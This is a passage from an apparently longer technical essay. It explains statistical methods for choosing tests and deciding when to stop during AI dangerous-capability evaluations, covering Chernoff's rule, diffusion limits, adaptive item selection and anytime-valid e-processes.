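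The rule itself did less well in another simulation with three coins, set up so that the best long-run plan was to flip the coins that were *not* under suspicion. Chernoff's rule took 201 flips on average. A rule by Box and Hill, which picks the test likely to reduce uncertainty most over all the hypotheses, took 140, although in theory it should have needed more flips than Chernoff's. Meeter and colleagues then changed Chernoff's rule to flip the coin of the strongest rival instead of choosing at random among the rivals, which brought the average down to 115. The two versions should perform equally well in the long run, so Chernoff's theorem can't show which one is better in practice.

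### Repairs

Several later papers deal with the early stage. Chernoff recounts that Kiefer and Sacks simplified the method and its proof in 1963 by splitting the campaign in two. The experimenter first takes a large preliminary sample, though its share of the whole campaign tends to zero as c shrinks, and uses it to guess the truth. She then chooses the best experiments for that guess and runs them as a second sample. She no longer has to reconsider the choice after every result, but Chernoff says this approach sidesteps the question of which experiments to run in the first sample.

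Naghshvar and Javidi have the experimenter use a mix of experiments that can tell every pair of hypotheses apart until the probability of one hypothesis passes a threshold above 50%, and then switch to Chernoff's rule. This also removes the need for an assumption in Chernoff's original proof, that every available experiment distinguishes every pair of hypotheses to some extent. The biology and cyber tests above don't meet that condition, since a cyber test can't tell a safe model from one that is dangerous only in biology. Chernoff had suggested running a more broadly informative experiment from time to time, for instance whenever the test number is a perfect square (six of the first 36 tests). Nitinawarat and colleagues similarly choose an experiment completely at random now and then.

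Naghshvar and Javidi's second criticism is that Chernoff's rule can be slow when there are many hypotheses. In a search for one target among many locations, for example, the rule always inspects the likeliest location, though inspecting large groups would narrow the search much faster at the start. If inspecting a group is no noisier than inspecting a single location, their method inspects groups first and then the likeliest location, and it performs almost as well as possible even as the number of locations grows.

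A model's ability may also lie anywhere on a scale, so there are infinitely many hypotheses. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's results to such problems. Models near the boundary between two verdicts are still difficult to classify. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds at a task more than half the time. A model with a 45% success rate has a divergence of only 0.005 from one with a 50% rate, so reaching the usual lead takes about 1,400 attempts. That number grows without limit as the true rate approaches 50%.

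Schwarz, and then Kiefer and Sacks, dealt with this by allowing an indifference zone, a range of abilities in which either verdict is acceptable. With a zone from 40% to 60%, the developer has to distinguish a model at 40% only from models at 60% or above, which takes about 85 attempts. The developer has to choose the zone, based on a judgement about the stakes, before applying the method to borderline models.

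Chernoff's method is optimal to first order. As the stakes grow, the ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost tends to 1, but the difference, counted in tests, can keep growing. Keener (1984), in *Second Order Efficiency in the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave conditions for a more exact form of efficiency. For two hypotheses, Naghshvar and Javidi show that their method stays within a fixed number of tests of the optimum, however large the stakes become.

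The order of tests can have little effect on the total number needed. Xing and Fellouris (2026), in *Active Sequential Signal Detection with Asynchronous Decisions*, consider several independent yes-or-no questions, each with its own source of data, when the experimenter can take only one observation at a time. For example, a developer might ask separately about biology, cyberattacks and manipulation. They prove that any sequence minimises the expected total number of observations, to first order, as long as the experimenter stops testing each question once it is settled.

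The order does affect how soon a danger is found. If the experimenter always tests the question with the strongest evidence of danger so far, a few misleading results can make them set aside the danger that would have been easiest to detect. Xing and Fellouris instead start with the easiest one and stay with it until they detect it or the evidence against it is fairly strong. Finding a danger early gives a developer more time to fix it, which may matter more than running slightly fewer tests.

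### Is a few dozen evaluations enough?

The length of a campaign grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. In the example with two hypotheses, making a mistake ten times as bad adds about four tests if the model is safe and two if it is dangerous. To justify 36 symmetric tests on a safe model, a mistake would have to be about 390 million times as bad as running one test. With tests this informative, a developer would stop long before the campaign became long in Chernoff's sense. With weak tests, however, a few dozen would be far too few. A symmetric test that is right 55% of the time has a divergence of 0.02, so the same lead takes about 340 tests.

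In short campaigns, details that become negligible in long ones are as large as the gains from choosing tests well. Each result of the symmetric test moves the total by 1.10, so a lead of 6.91 requires seven more results on one side than on the other. A developer who ran only this test would need 14.0 tests on average instead of 12.6. A success on the near-proof test moves the total further. Two successes give a lead of 7.38, which is enough to stop, but two successes and one failure give 6.88, which is just short.

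Naghshvar and Javidi's formula for two hypotheses takes the starting belief into account. With a starting belief of 25% and L = 1,000, it gives an expected total cost equal to 9.6 tests when both tests are available and 11.6 when only the symmetric test is. Being able to choose therefore saves the equivalent of about two tests, but this estimate is rough because the formula leaves out an error of bounded size, and rounding alone accounted for 1.4 tests in the calculation above.

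The extra accuracy has some value. In the symmetric example, waiting for a lead of seven results reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to about 0.05%, half the 0.1% implied by c = 0.001. Similarly, when Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, applied Chernoff's rule to questions from a national science assessment, the classical limit was a poor estimate of the number of questions the rule used. A bound based on the error rates the rule actually achieved was much closer.

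The guarantee is weaker with many hypotheses. Naghshvar and Javidi's general upper bound for the version with Chernoff's second phase has an error term of order (log L)^¾. If we ignore the unknown constants, this term is 62% of log L when L is 1,000, and it falls to 10% only when L has more than 4,000 digits.

A few dozen evaluations are therefore too few for Chernoff's theorem to settle the order of testing. His rule is a reasonable way to choose the next test once one hypothesis is well ahead and several tests remain. But in a campaign of 12 tests, the developer may run four or five before any hypothesis is reliably ahead, and choosing the last one or two requires knowing which results could still change the decision.

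## Why do test choice and stopping time separate in the diffusion limit?

Chernoff's rule can ignore the stopping rule because the end of testing is far off. Araman and Caldentey separate test choice from stopping however soon testing ends, by making each test very weak and letting the developer run a great many of them. The belief then moves in tiny steps, and over a tiny step the only difference between tests that matters is how widely they spread the belief. The test that spreads it fastest is therefore best wherever the developer plans to stop.

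### The model

Araman and Caldentey's *Diffusion Approximations for a Class of Sequential Experimentation Problems* (2022), the published version of their preprint, starts with an online seller whose website visitors vote on new designs. The seller decides which designs to show each visitor, when to stop the vote and which products to launch. Each vote is quick to collect but provides little information.

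The general form has two hypotheses and a finite list of final actions. p is still the belief that the model is dangerous, and G(p) is still the payoff from deciding now, but G must never be negative. The payoffs used so far meet this condition because G(p) is the larger of 1 − 10p and zero.

The menu of tests is also finite, and Chernoff's assumptions about known probabilities and independent results still apply. Tests are free, but the experimenter doesn't control their timing. Chances to run one arrive at random, on average Λ times per unit of time, whichever test she picks. Only delay hurts. A payoff received at time t is worth e^(−rt) times its face value, where r is the discount rate, so the experimenter chooses her tests and her stopping time τ to maximise

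E[ e^(−rτ) G(p at time τ) ]

The equation for the value function changes slightly from the one given earlier:

V(p) = max { G(p), Λ/(Λ + r) × maxₑ E V(pₑ) }

The experimenter multiplies the value by the same factor for every test instead of subtracting a separate cost for each. With eight tests a year and a discount rate of 0.5, the factor is 8/8.5, so waiting for one more result reduces the value by about 6%. She still can't make the two decisions separately, because she needs V to rank the tests.

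### Making the tests weak and frequent

Araman and Caldentey next consider a sequence of problems numbered by k. In problem k, tests arrive k times as often, and the probability of a result x is approximately

Q(x) × (1 + α(x)/√k)

Here Q(x) is a baseline probability shared by dangerous and safe models. The shift α(x) equals α_D(x) if the model is dangerous and α_S(x) if it is safe. As k grows, dangerous and safe models become harder to tell apart with one test.

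For example, a test might give a clean result for 50% of safe models and, when k = 1, for 25% of dangerous ones. The rate for dangerous models rises to 47.5% when k = 100 and to 49.75% when k = 10,000, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result (dangerous to safe) rises from 0.5 to 0.95 to 0.995.

The square root keeps the amount learned per unit of time steady. A step of size 1/√k has a variance of order 1/k, so k such steps have a total variance of order 1. If the shifts shrank like 1/k instead, the belief would hardly move over k tests, and if they didn't shrink at all, the developer would learn the truth almost at once.

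Bayes' rule gives the size of each step. Let q_D and q_S be the probabilities of result x for a dangerous and a safe model. The result moves the belief by

p(1 − p) × (q_D − q_S) / (p q_D + (1 − p) q_S)

The denominator is the overall probability of x. Multiplying each step by that probability and summing over x gives zero, because q_D and q_S both sum to 1. The belief therefore has no drift, which means the developer's expected belief after the next test equals its current belief.

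Squaring the steps before averaging them gives their variance:

p²(1 − p)² × Σ (q_D − q_S)² / (p q_D + (1 − p) q_S)

As k grows, the denominator approaches Q(x) and the difference q_D − q_S approaches Q(x)(α_D(x) − α_S(x))/√k. The variance from one test becomes p²(1 − p)² S/k, where

S = Σ Q(x) (α_D(x) − α_S(x))²

With kΛ tests per unit of time, k cancels out and the variance per unit of time is ΛS p²(1 − p)². Araman and Caldentey prove that the belief approaches a continuous random path, described by

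dp = σ p(1 − p) dW, with σ² = ΛS

W is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a period of length h has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance h. The number σ is the test's volatility, the rate at which the test makes the belief spread out. Convergence follows from a standard theorem on random processes, because the drift is zero, the variance converges to this limit, and jumps above any fixed size disappear in the limit.

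Before the limit, the belief p appears in the denominator of the variance formula, so one test may spread the belief more at p = 0.2 and another at p = 0.8. In the limit, p appears only in the factor p²(1 − p)², which is the same for every test. This factor slows all learning when the belief is close to 0 or 1, but the test with the highest volatility at one belief still has the highest volatility at every other.

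### The argument by changing the clock

Suppose the developer has decided to stop when its belief reaches 0.1 or 0.9, and can choose between a test with a squared volatility of 1 and one with a squared volatility of 4. Speeding up a Brownian path by a factor of four doubles its volatility. The second test therefore moves the belief along the same random paths as the first, but four times as fast.

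A belief that starts at 0.5 is equally likely to reach 0.1 or 0.9 first, whichever test the developer runs. The final verdict is wrong 10% of the time in either case. The tests differ only in how long the developer waits for it.

The same reasoning covers a developer that switches between tests as its belief changes. Imagine a reference clock on which the belief always moves as if the volatility were 1. If the belief reaches the stopping set at time s on this clock, the real time taken is

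T = ∫ du / σ²(u), from u = 0 to u = s

where σ(u) is the volatility of the test in use at moment u on the reference clock. The choice of tests has no effect on the path or on where it ends, so it affects the discounted payoff e^(−rT) G only through T. Since G is never negative, a shorter T is never worse. The developer makes T as short as possible on every path by always using the test with the highest volatility, and that is the same test at every belief.

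This argument holds for any stopping set. The same test is best whether the developer's thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, 0.02 and 0.3, or values that make no sense for its payoffs. Araman and Caldentey call their result the maximum-volatility rule. Under this rule, in the limit, the developer picks one test and repeats it until it stops testing, so it must be able to keep drawing fresh results from that test.

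This result requires that G not be negative. If every available action led to a loss, delay would help, because discounting shrinks losses as well as gains, so the slowest test would be best. The result would still hold if every test carried the same charge per unit of time, since the fastest test also minimizes the total charge.

### The argument from curvature

Araman and Caldentey also give a shorter argument, which starts from the value function. If a test moves the belief by a small amount η, the value changes by approximately

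V(p + η) − V(p) ≈ V′(p) η + ½ V″(p) η²

The average of η is zero, so the first term vanishes on average and the expected gain from the test is ½ V″(p) E[η²]. The curvature V″(p) depends on the stopping rule but is the same for every available test, so it affects how much testing is worth at this belief but not which test is best. As long as V″(p) is positive, the best test is the one for which the variance of η, E[η²], is largest.

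V never curves downwards. A complete plan specifies which test to run and when to stop after every possible series of results. Each plan has one expected payoff if the model is dangerous and another if it is safe, so its overall expected payoff is a straight line in p. V(p) is the height of the highest such line at p, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines never curves downwards.

The approximation is good only when each test moves the belief by a small amount. In the earlier example, starting from a belief of 25%, one run of the task suite moves the belief with a variance of 0.027, compared with 0.003 for the strict audit, yet the audit is the better choice when only one test is left. When steps are this large, the developer has to know the value at each belief the test could produce, not just the curvature at 25%.

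### Which test wins in an example

Araman and Caldentey apply the rule to their example with four actions. They first drop three of the nine experiments because others dominate them. The example is abstract, but one can read the first hypothesis as "the model is safe", the second as "the model is dangerous", and one of the two outcomes as a clean result.

| Experiment | Clean result if safe | Clean result if dangerous, k = 1 | Clean result if dangerous, k = 10,000 | Score S |
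|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 19.84% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 30% | 9% | 29.79% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 40% | 16% | 39.76% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 49.75% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 60% | 36% | 59.76% | 0.24 |
| 7 | 70% | 49% | 69.79% | 0.21 |

The scores are easy to work out. Let Q be the baseline probability of a clean result. In this example α_S is zero, and α_D is −(1 − Q) for a clean result and Q for the other one. The score is therefore

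S = Q(1 − Q)² + (1 − Q)Q² = Q(1 − Q)

The score is largest at Q = 0.5, so experiment 5 is best. The score does not depend on the payoffs of the four actions. Araman and Caldentey solved the problem numerically for k = 10,000 and found that experiment 5 was best at every belief where testing was worthwhile. With k = 1, the best experiment varied with the belief.

The choice of experiment substantially affects how long testing takes. With k = 100, a developer that starts at 0.5 and stops at 0.1 or 0.9 needs about 1,400 results if it uses experiment 5, but about 2,200 if it uses experiment 2.

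The best baseline Q depends on how the gap between the rates of clean results for safe and dangerous models changes with Q. If that gap is g/√k, a test with two possible results has a score of g²/(Q(1 − Q)). In Araman and Caldentey's example, g equals Q(1 − Q), so the gap and the score are both highest at a baseline of 50%. If every test had the same gap, the best would be the one with a baseline closest to 0% or 100%, because its results would vary least by chance.

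### Why the leading hypothesis stops mattering

Under Chernoff's rule, the preferred test can change when the leading hypothesis changes, because a test's Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which hypothesis is true. When two distributions are almost the same, however, the divergence is nearly equal in both directions. Expanding the logarithms shows that both approach S/(2k), half the score of one weak test. Three of the experiments above show the change.

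| Experiment | If safe, k = 1 | If dangerous, k = 1 | If safe, k = 100 | If dangerous, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.00108 | 0.00106 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.00122 | 0.00121 |
| 5 | 0.144 | 0.131 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |

With k = 1, Chernoff's rule is to run experiment 3 while the model looks safe and experiment 4 while it looks dangerous. With k = 100, the rule is to run experiment 5 in both cases, which matches the maximum-volatility rule. A developer with weak tests doesn't have to guess whether the model is safe before choosing a test, so misleading early results can't make it choose a worse test.

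The two measures of speed also match. With kΛ tests per unit of time, evidence for the true hypothesis builds up at an average rate of kΛ × S/(2k) = σ²/2. Someone who knew which hypothesis was true would expect the developer's log odds to move towards it at this rate. The developer's belief has no drift only because the developer doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

### When to stop

The separation runs one way, since the thresholds still depend on the volatility of the chosen test. While testing is worthwhile, the value function satisfies

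½ σ² p²(1 − p)² V″(p) = r V(p)

The left side is the rate at which the developer gains from learning, and the right side is the rate at which it loses from delay. Every solution has the form

V(p) = C₁ (1 − p)^γ p^(1−γ) + C₂ p^γ (1 − p)^(1−γ), with γ = ½ (1 + √(1 + 8r/σ²))

With two possible actions, the continuation region is normally an interval around the belief at which the actions are equally good. This leaves four unknowns, the constants C₁ and C₂ and the two thresholds, so the developer needs four equations. Value matching gives two by requiring V to equal the payoff from stopping at each threshold. Smooth pasting gives the other two by requiring V to have the same slope as that payoff at each threshold. If the slopes differed, V would have a corner at the threshold, and the developer could do better by moving the threshold.

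In one of Araman and Caldentey's examples, the first action yields 3p and the second yields 4 − 5p, so they are equally good at p = 0.5. The discount rate is 1 and the squared volatility is 4. One can find the thresholds by guessing the lower one and drawing the curve for V that leaves the line 4 − 5p smoothly at that point. From a guess of 0.1, the curve stays above the line 3p. From 0.43, it crosses that line. From 0.295, it just touches the line, and solving the equations gives a contact point of about 0.715. The experimenter should therefore test while the belief is between 0.295 and 0.715. Araman and Caldentey prove that a function meeting these conditions is the best achievable value.

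With a squared volatility of 1, the same equations give thresholds of about 0.428 and 0.574, so an experimenter with a slower test stops on much weaker evidence.

Araman and Caldentey also find how long testing takes on average. Call the lower threshold a and the upper one b. Starting from p, the belief reaches b first with probability

m = (p − a)/(b − a)

and the expected duration is

m T(b) + (1 − m) T(a) − T(p), with T(p) = (2/σ²)(2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p))

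With a starting value of 0.5 and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, this comes to 0.88 units of time when the squared volatility is 4 and 3.52 when it is 1. So if the thresholds are fixed, a test with a quarter of the squared volatility takes four times as long. The result is very different if the experimenter adjusts the thresholds to suit the test.

| Squared volatility | Expected duration with thresholds 0.1 and 0.9 | Best thresholds in the example | Expected duration with the best thresholds |
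|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.295 and 0.715 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 3.52 | 0.428 and 0.574 | 0.09 |

With the best thresholds for each test, the slower test leads to a campaign less than half as long. The experimenter learns less from each unit of delay, so they stop sooner. A developer that fixed its thresholds before choosing a test would still pick the right test, but it could easily test for far too long or stop too early.

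The release problem has an even simpler solution. With payoffs of 1 − 10p for release and zero for withholding, the developer should release the model once its belief has fallen to

a = (γ − 1)/(10γ − 1)

With a discount rate of 1, this threshold is 2.9% for a squared volatility of 4 and 5.3% for a squared volatility of 1. As the test becomes useless, the threshold rises towards 10%, which is the threshold for a developer that has to decide immediately.

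This version has no upper threshold. Withholding the model is worth nothing, tests are free, and there is always some chance that the model will turn out to be safe, so the developer never has a reason to give up. It would keep testing even as the model looked more and more dangerous. An upper threshold appears if giving up has some value, for instance by freeing staff to work on the next model, or if testing costs something.

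A developer may have more than two actions, such as a full release, a release to selected customers and no release. Araman and Caldentey show that the developer can solve the stopping problem for each pair of actions separately and then take the highest of the resulting values at each belief. There can be several separate continuation regions, each around a belief at which the best action changes, but the best test is the same in all of them.

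### Other results from diffusion limits

Statisticians had used diffusions to study when to stop testing long before Araman and Caldentey. Chernoff did so in a 1961 paper on testing the mean of a normal distribution, and again with Breakwell in 1964. Araman and Caldentey allow tests with any finite set of results, so the data need not be normal. Normal distributions appear only in the limit, when many small steps add up.

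Wager and Xu (2022), in *Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments* (published as *Weak Signal Asymptotics for Sequentially Randomized Experiments*), use the same scaling for a different problem. Their experimenter repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards and wants to lose as little reward as possible along the way. Over n rounds, they let the differences between the average rewards shrink like 1/√n, because finding the best action would become trivial as n grew if the differences stayed fixed. They show that a broad class of randomised rules then approaches a diffusion, which they also describe by changing the clock on a Brownian path. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, so their experimenter has no stopping decision to separate from the choice of action.

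*How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2022) gives a result closer to separation. An experimenter compares two treatments, pays a constant amount per unit of time, and wants to limit the worst-case loss from sampling costs and from choosing the wrong treatment. The best strategy divides observations in proportion to the standard deviations of the treatments' outcomes. If these are 3 and 1, the first treatment gets 75% of the observations throughout, whatever the cost of sampling or the results so far.

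The stopping rule does depend on the cost of sampling. The experimenter stops when a running measure of the difference between the treatments reaches a threshold, and making sampling eight times as expensive halves that threshold. As in Araman and Caldentey's model, the experimenter can first decide how to sample, and needs the cost only to decide when to stop. On average, the rule needs 40% fewer observations than a fixed-size experiment to reach the same expected loss from wrong choices.

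Test choice and stopping time separate here for a slightly different reason. In the worst case for the experimenter, only two states of the world are possible, and the evidence builds up at the same speed and with the same volatility however she divides her observations, so no sampling rule does better than another. Adusumilli contrasts this with earlier work by Liang and colleagues, who start from a normal distribution of beliefs about the two treatments. In their setting, the best division of observations changes over time but still doesn't depend on the results.

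## Does the separation hold for the questions inside one evaluation?

An evaluation with hundreds of short questions comes closer to the diffusion limit than most tests a developer runs. Suppose dangerous models answer a typical question correctly 60% of the time and safe models 50% of the time. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and a wrong one 0.8, so a 25% belief that the model is dangerous rises to about 29% after a right answer or falls to about 21% after a wrong one. The divergence is 0.020 whether the model is dangerous or safe, and it takes about 340 questions to reach the lead of 6.91 used earlier. Short questions also cost about the same, and a developer can shuffle them so that the first hundred are no easier than the last.

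The fit is not perfect. Under the maximum-volatility rule, the developer repeats one test, which requires fresh results. Asking one question ten times is less informative than asking ten different questions, because a model that got it wrong once will probably get it wrong again. A large bank of similar questions solves this problem until the developer has used up the best ones. Such an evaluation also usually measures a score on a scale, so there are more than two hypotheses, and the best question can change as the estimate of the score changes.

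### Stopping when the score is precise enough

Pilditch's paper introduces optstop, a free software package that deals only with when to stop testing. It computes a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. Testing ends when the interval is narrow enough. The default probability is 97%, and in the main experiment the required width was 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points either way.

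The package applies this rule at two levels. It can stop asking a question that the model has answered several times once the success rate on that question is clear. It stops testing the whole group of questions, usually one model's attempts at one task, once the average is clear. The group estimate partly pools the questions, so the estimate for a question with few answers also uses answers to the others. If the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, optstop ends testing anyway.

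Pilditch tried the optstop package on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level. Each combination had about 200 questions, asked ten times apiece, for 2,000 planned trials (1,980 in one case). Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped.

| Scoring | Trials saved | Average saving | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 59–84% | 73% | 0.006 |
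| Grade from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% | 0.001 |
| Continuous score | 93–97% | 95% | 0.011 |

Stopping early changed the score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuous scores needed the fewest trials because each one carries more information than a right-or-wrong mark. Stopping early also tended to save more trials near the top and bottom of the scale, where results vary less.

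Stopping quickly when the success rate is near zero is a problem in safety testing, because a rare success may be what the developer is looking for. A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has about a 30% chance of failing 120 times in a row. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit. None of the nine combinations triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time.

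In an appendix, Pilditch tests the safeguard on simulated answers with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, testing continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. But Pilditch set the safeguard to apply below 10% instead of the default 1%. Because 2.7% is above the default limit, the safeguard might not have applied in time to prevent the early stop under the default settings.

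A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In simulations with known success rates, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

The stopping rule also restricts how the developer chooses questions, because it assumes that questions within a group are interchangeable and arrive in random order. Pilditch warns that choosing questions adaptively may make the stopping decisions invalid. For the 0-to-10 grades, the savings rose from 57–92% to 96–97% when Pilditch replayed the same data in 15 random orders.

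### Looking at the results more than once

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if the developer fixes the number of questions beforehand and looks at the result once. A developer that looks after every batch and stops when the result seems clear has several chances to be misled by luck. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm with one look, five equally spaced looks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. A Bayesian interval like optstop's needs no correction for repeated looks, because the belief depends only on the results, but it does need a good statistical model.

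*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction that Pocock devised in the 1970s and that has long been used in clinical trials. The developer sets the maximum number of looks at the data in advance and applies the same stricter limit at each one. With five looks, a difference has to be 2.41 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96.

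The IBM team applied this to 206 models that work with both images and text, using a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points took about 20% of the examples. A margin of 2 points took about 30%, and 1.5 points took about half. Beyond that, more data helped little. Going from 8,000 examples to the full set reduced the interval's width only from 2.9 points to 2.7, because the benchmark gives its datasets equal weight and the small, variable ones limited the precision.

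Different stopping rules can use the same stream of questions. In one experiment, Arviv and colleagues stopped testing a model as soon as it was clearly below 60 points, which dropped 86 weak models early, and tested the others until the margin was 2 points. This took 30% of the examples, compared with 50% when they tested every model to the 2-point margin. A safety developer could use a similar rule to stop when a model is clearly above or below a danger threshold.

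### Choosing the next question

Adaptive question selection comes from item response theory, the statistical theory behind many computerised exams. A common version gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The Fisher information of a question measures how much an answer to it helps to pin down θ. In this model it is

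I = a² P (1 − P)

A question gives the most information about ability when the test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a test made of easy or very hard questions must be much longer to reach the same standard error. The table uses a discrimination of a = 1 and a target standard error of 0.2.

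| Difficulty minus ability | Chance of a right answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 127 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.10 | 238 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.05 | 553 |

In the diffusion limit, the question with the most Fisher information also has the highest volatility for telling apart two abilities that differ by a small amount h. The gap between the two abilities' success rates is about h times the slope of the curve, or h × aP(1 − P). A test's volatility in this limit is the squared gap divided by P(1 − P), which here is about h² times the Fisher information I.

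If the developer already had a good estimate of the ability, it could rank the questions by information and ask them in that order. This order gives the most total information after any number of questions, so it reaches any required precision with the fewest questions. The developer can find the order without knowing the required precision.

In practice the ability estimate changes during the test, and the ranking of questions changes with it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system that starts with a question of middling difficulty. After each answer, ATLAS updates the ability estimate and picks at random among the five remaining questions with the most Fisher information. It asks between 30 and 500 questions, stopping within that range once the standard error falls below a limit. The limit does not affect which question it picks.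 *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also selects questions by Fisher information but asks a fixed number of them, so the same selection rule can work with quite different stopping rules.

ATLAS used 41 of the 5,600 questions in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 by 0.157 on average, on a scale where most models lie between about −3 and 3.

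The theory behind this method concerns long tests. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) proves that selection by Fisher information is asymptotically optimal in the Rasch model, where every question has the same a. *Item Response Theory* (2021) treats finding the best combination of selection and stopping as a single sequential decision problem, and traces the two parts to Wald and Chernoff.

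Short tests have the same weakness as Chernoff's rule, since the first few answers can give a poor estimate and so lead to poorly chosen questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) measured the effect on a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The study used 287 past runs to calibrate the methods and another 287 to test them. The table gives the average error in the estimated score, in percentage points.

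| Questions asked | Random choice | Fixed subset of varied difficulty | Adaptive choice, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Adaptive choice is the worst of the three methods at 50 questions and the best at 200. A developer choosing among them would therefore need to know roughly when it would stop, which should be unnecessary if the separation holds. Much of this problem comes from describing the agent by a single ability. A version with several abilities had a lower error than both random choice and the one-ability version at every test length, with 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200. The team still adopted the fixed subsets because their system runs questions in parallel and they wanted to compare the same questions across runs.

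Separation also weakens when testing can stop for some models or questions and continue for others. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, rank several models at once and choose each question by Fisher information. Their method used 2% of the available items, and its confident judgements about which of two models was better were right 99% of the time. The stopping threshold affects which models get more questions, though not which question each one gets. A model gets no more questions once its place relative to its neighbours is clear at the chosen level of confidence, so a stricter level keeps more models in testing. Likewise, optstop's limit for single questions affects which questions the model has to answer again.

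The position of a pass mark can also affect which question is best, even when the required confidence does not. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) discusses pass-or-fail exams, for which researchers have considered Wald's test as the stopping rule. In these exams, the most useful question may be one that is informative at the pass mark rather than at the test-taker's estimated ability. Balsubramani compares both ways of choosing questions with Chernoff's rule and random selection, using a stopping rule whose error guarantee holds for all four.

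All these methods of choosing questions require estimates of how hard the questions are. ATLAS used results from more than 3,000 models, and Balkır and colleagues estimate that calibration saves as much work as it takes after about 70 model evaluations. A developer with a new test for a dangerous ability may have results from only a few models, perhaps none of them dangerous. Pilditch designed optstop to work without a calibrated question bank partly for this reason.

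### Evidence that stays valid under any schedule

A developer that both chooses questions adaptively and stops when it likes needs a stronger guarantee than Pocock's correction provides. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, use e-processes, which are running measures of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the hypothesis at odds that are fair at best. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

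A running product of likelihood ratios is a simple example. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model is safe. In the example with success rates of 60% and 50%, a right answer multiplies the product by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. For a safe model, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. Suppose the evaluation also includes harder questions, which dangerous models get right 20% of the time and safe ones 10%. Their factors are 2 and about 0.89, which also average 1 for a safe model.

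The average factor for a safe model is therefore 1 whichever type of question the developer asks next, as long as the developer chooses it before seeing the answer. If the developer raises the alarm when the product reaches 20, a safe model will trigger it at most 5% of the time, however often the developer checks the product and however it picks the questions. Sandoval and colleagues prove the general result for any finite set of data sources. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the same guarantee to audits in which the auditor adapts the sampling. *CELEUS* (2026) combines e-processes with the selection of informative samples, and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough.

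The guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many questions the test needs. If the model is dangerous, reaching 20 takes about 149 questions of the first type, 67 of the harder type, or 93 if the developer alternates. All three schedules are valid, though the slowest needs more than twice as many questions as the fastest. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that a badly designed test can be valid and still have no power to detect anything.

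Sandoval and colleagues' algorithm, SPRUCE, is meant to find the fastest source. For each source, it estimates how quickly evidence could grow, adds a margin that is larger for sources it has tried less, and picks the source with the highest total. The permitted error rate α does not affect the choice. As α approaches zero, the expected number of observations approaches log(1/α) divided by the growth rate of the best source, as if the tester had known that source from the start. This is close to Chernoff's result and, like it, holds only when stopping is a long way off. Neither α nor the e-process measures whether another question is worth its cost.

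SPRUCE also tests the hypothesis that no source shows an effect, and rejects it when at least one does. A developer could use this test to raise an alarm if a model is dangerous in any of several fields, but the absence of an alarm would not be evidence of safety. To support release, the developer would have to test the hypothesis that the model is dangerous and reject it in every field. If the chance of passing a dangerous model can be at most 0.1%, the product must reach 1,000, which takes about 340 questions of the first type in a single field.

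### From a precise score to a release decision

Suppose a developer treats a model as potentially dangerous if it would score above 20% on the full evaluation. Under the precision rule in Pilditch's experiment, testing would continue if the interval ran from 45% to 65%, because that is much too wide, even though the whole interval is above the threshold. Testing would stop if the interval ran from 18% to 22%, when the score could still be on either side of 20%. Pilditch and Lin measured errors in scores and rankings, and acknowledge that they did not measure how often a shorter test would change a release decision.

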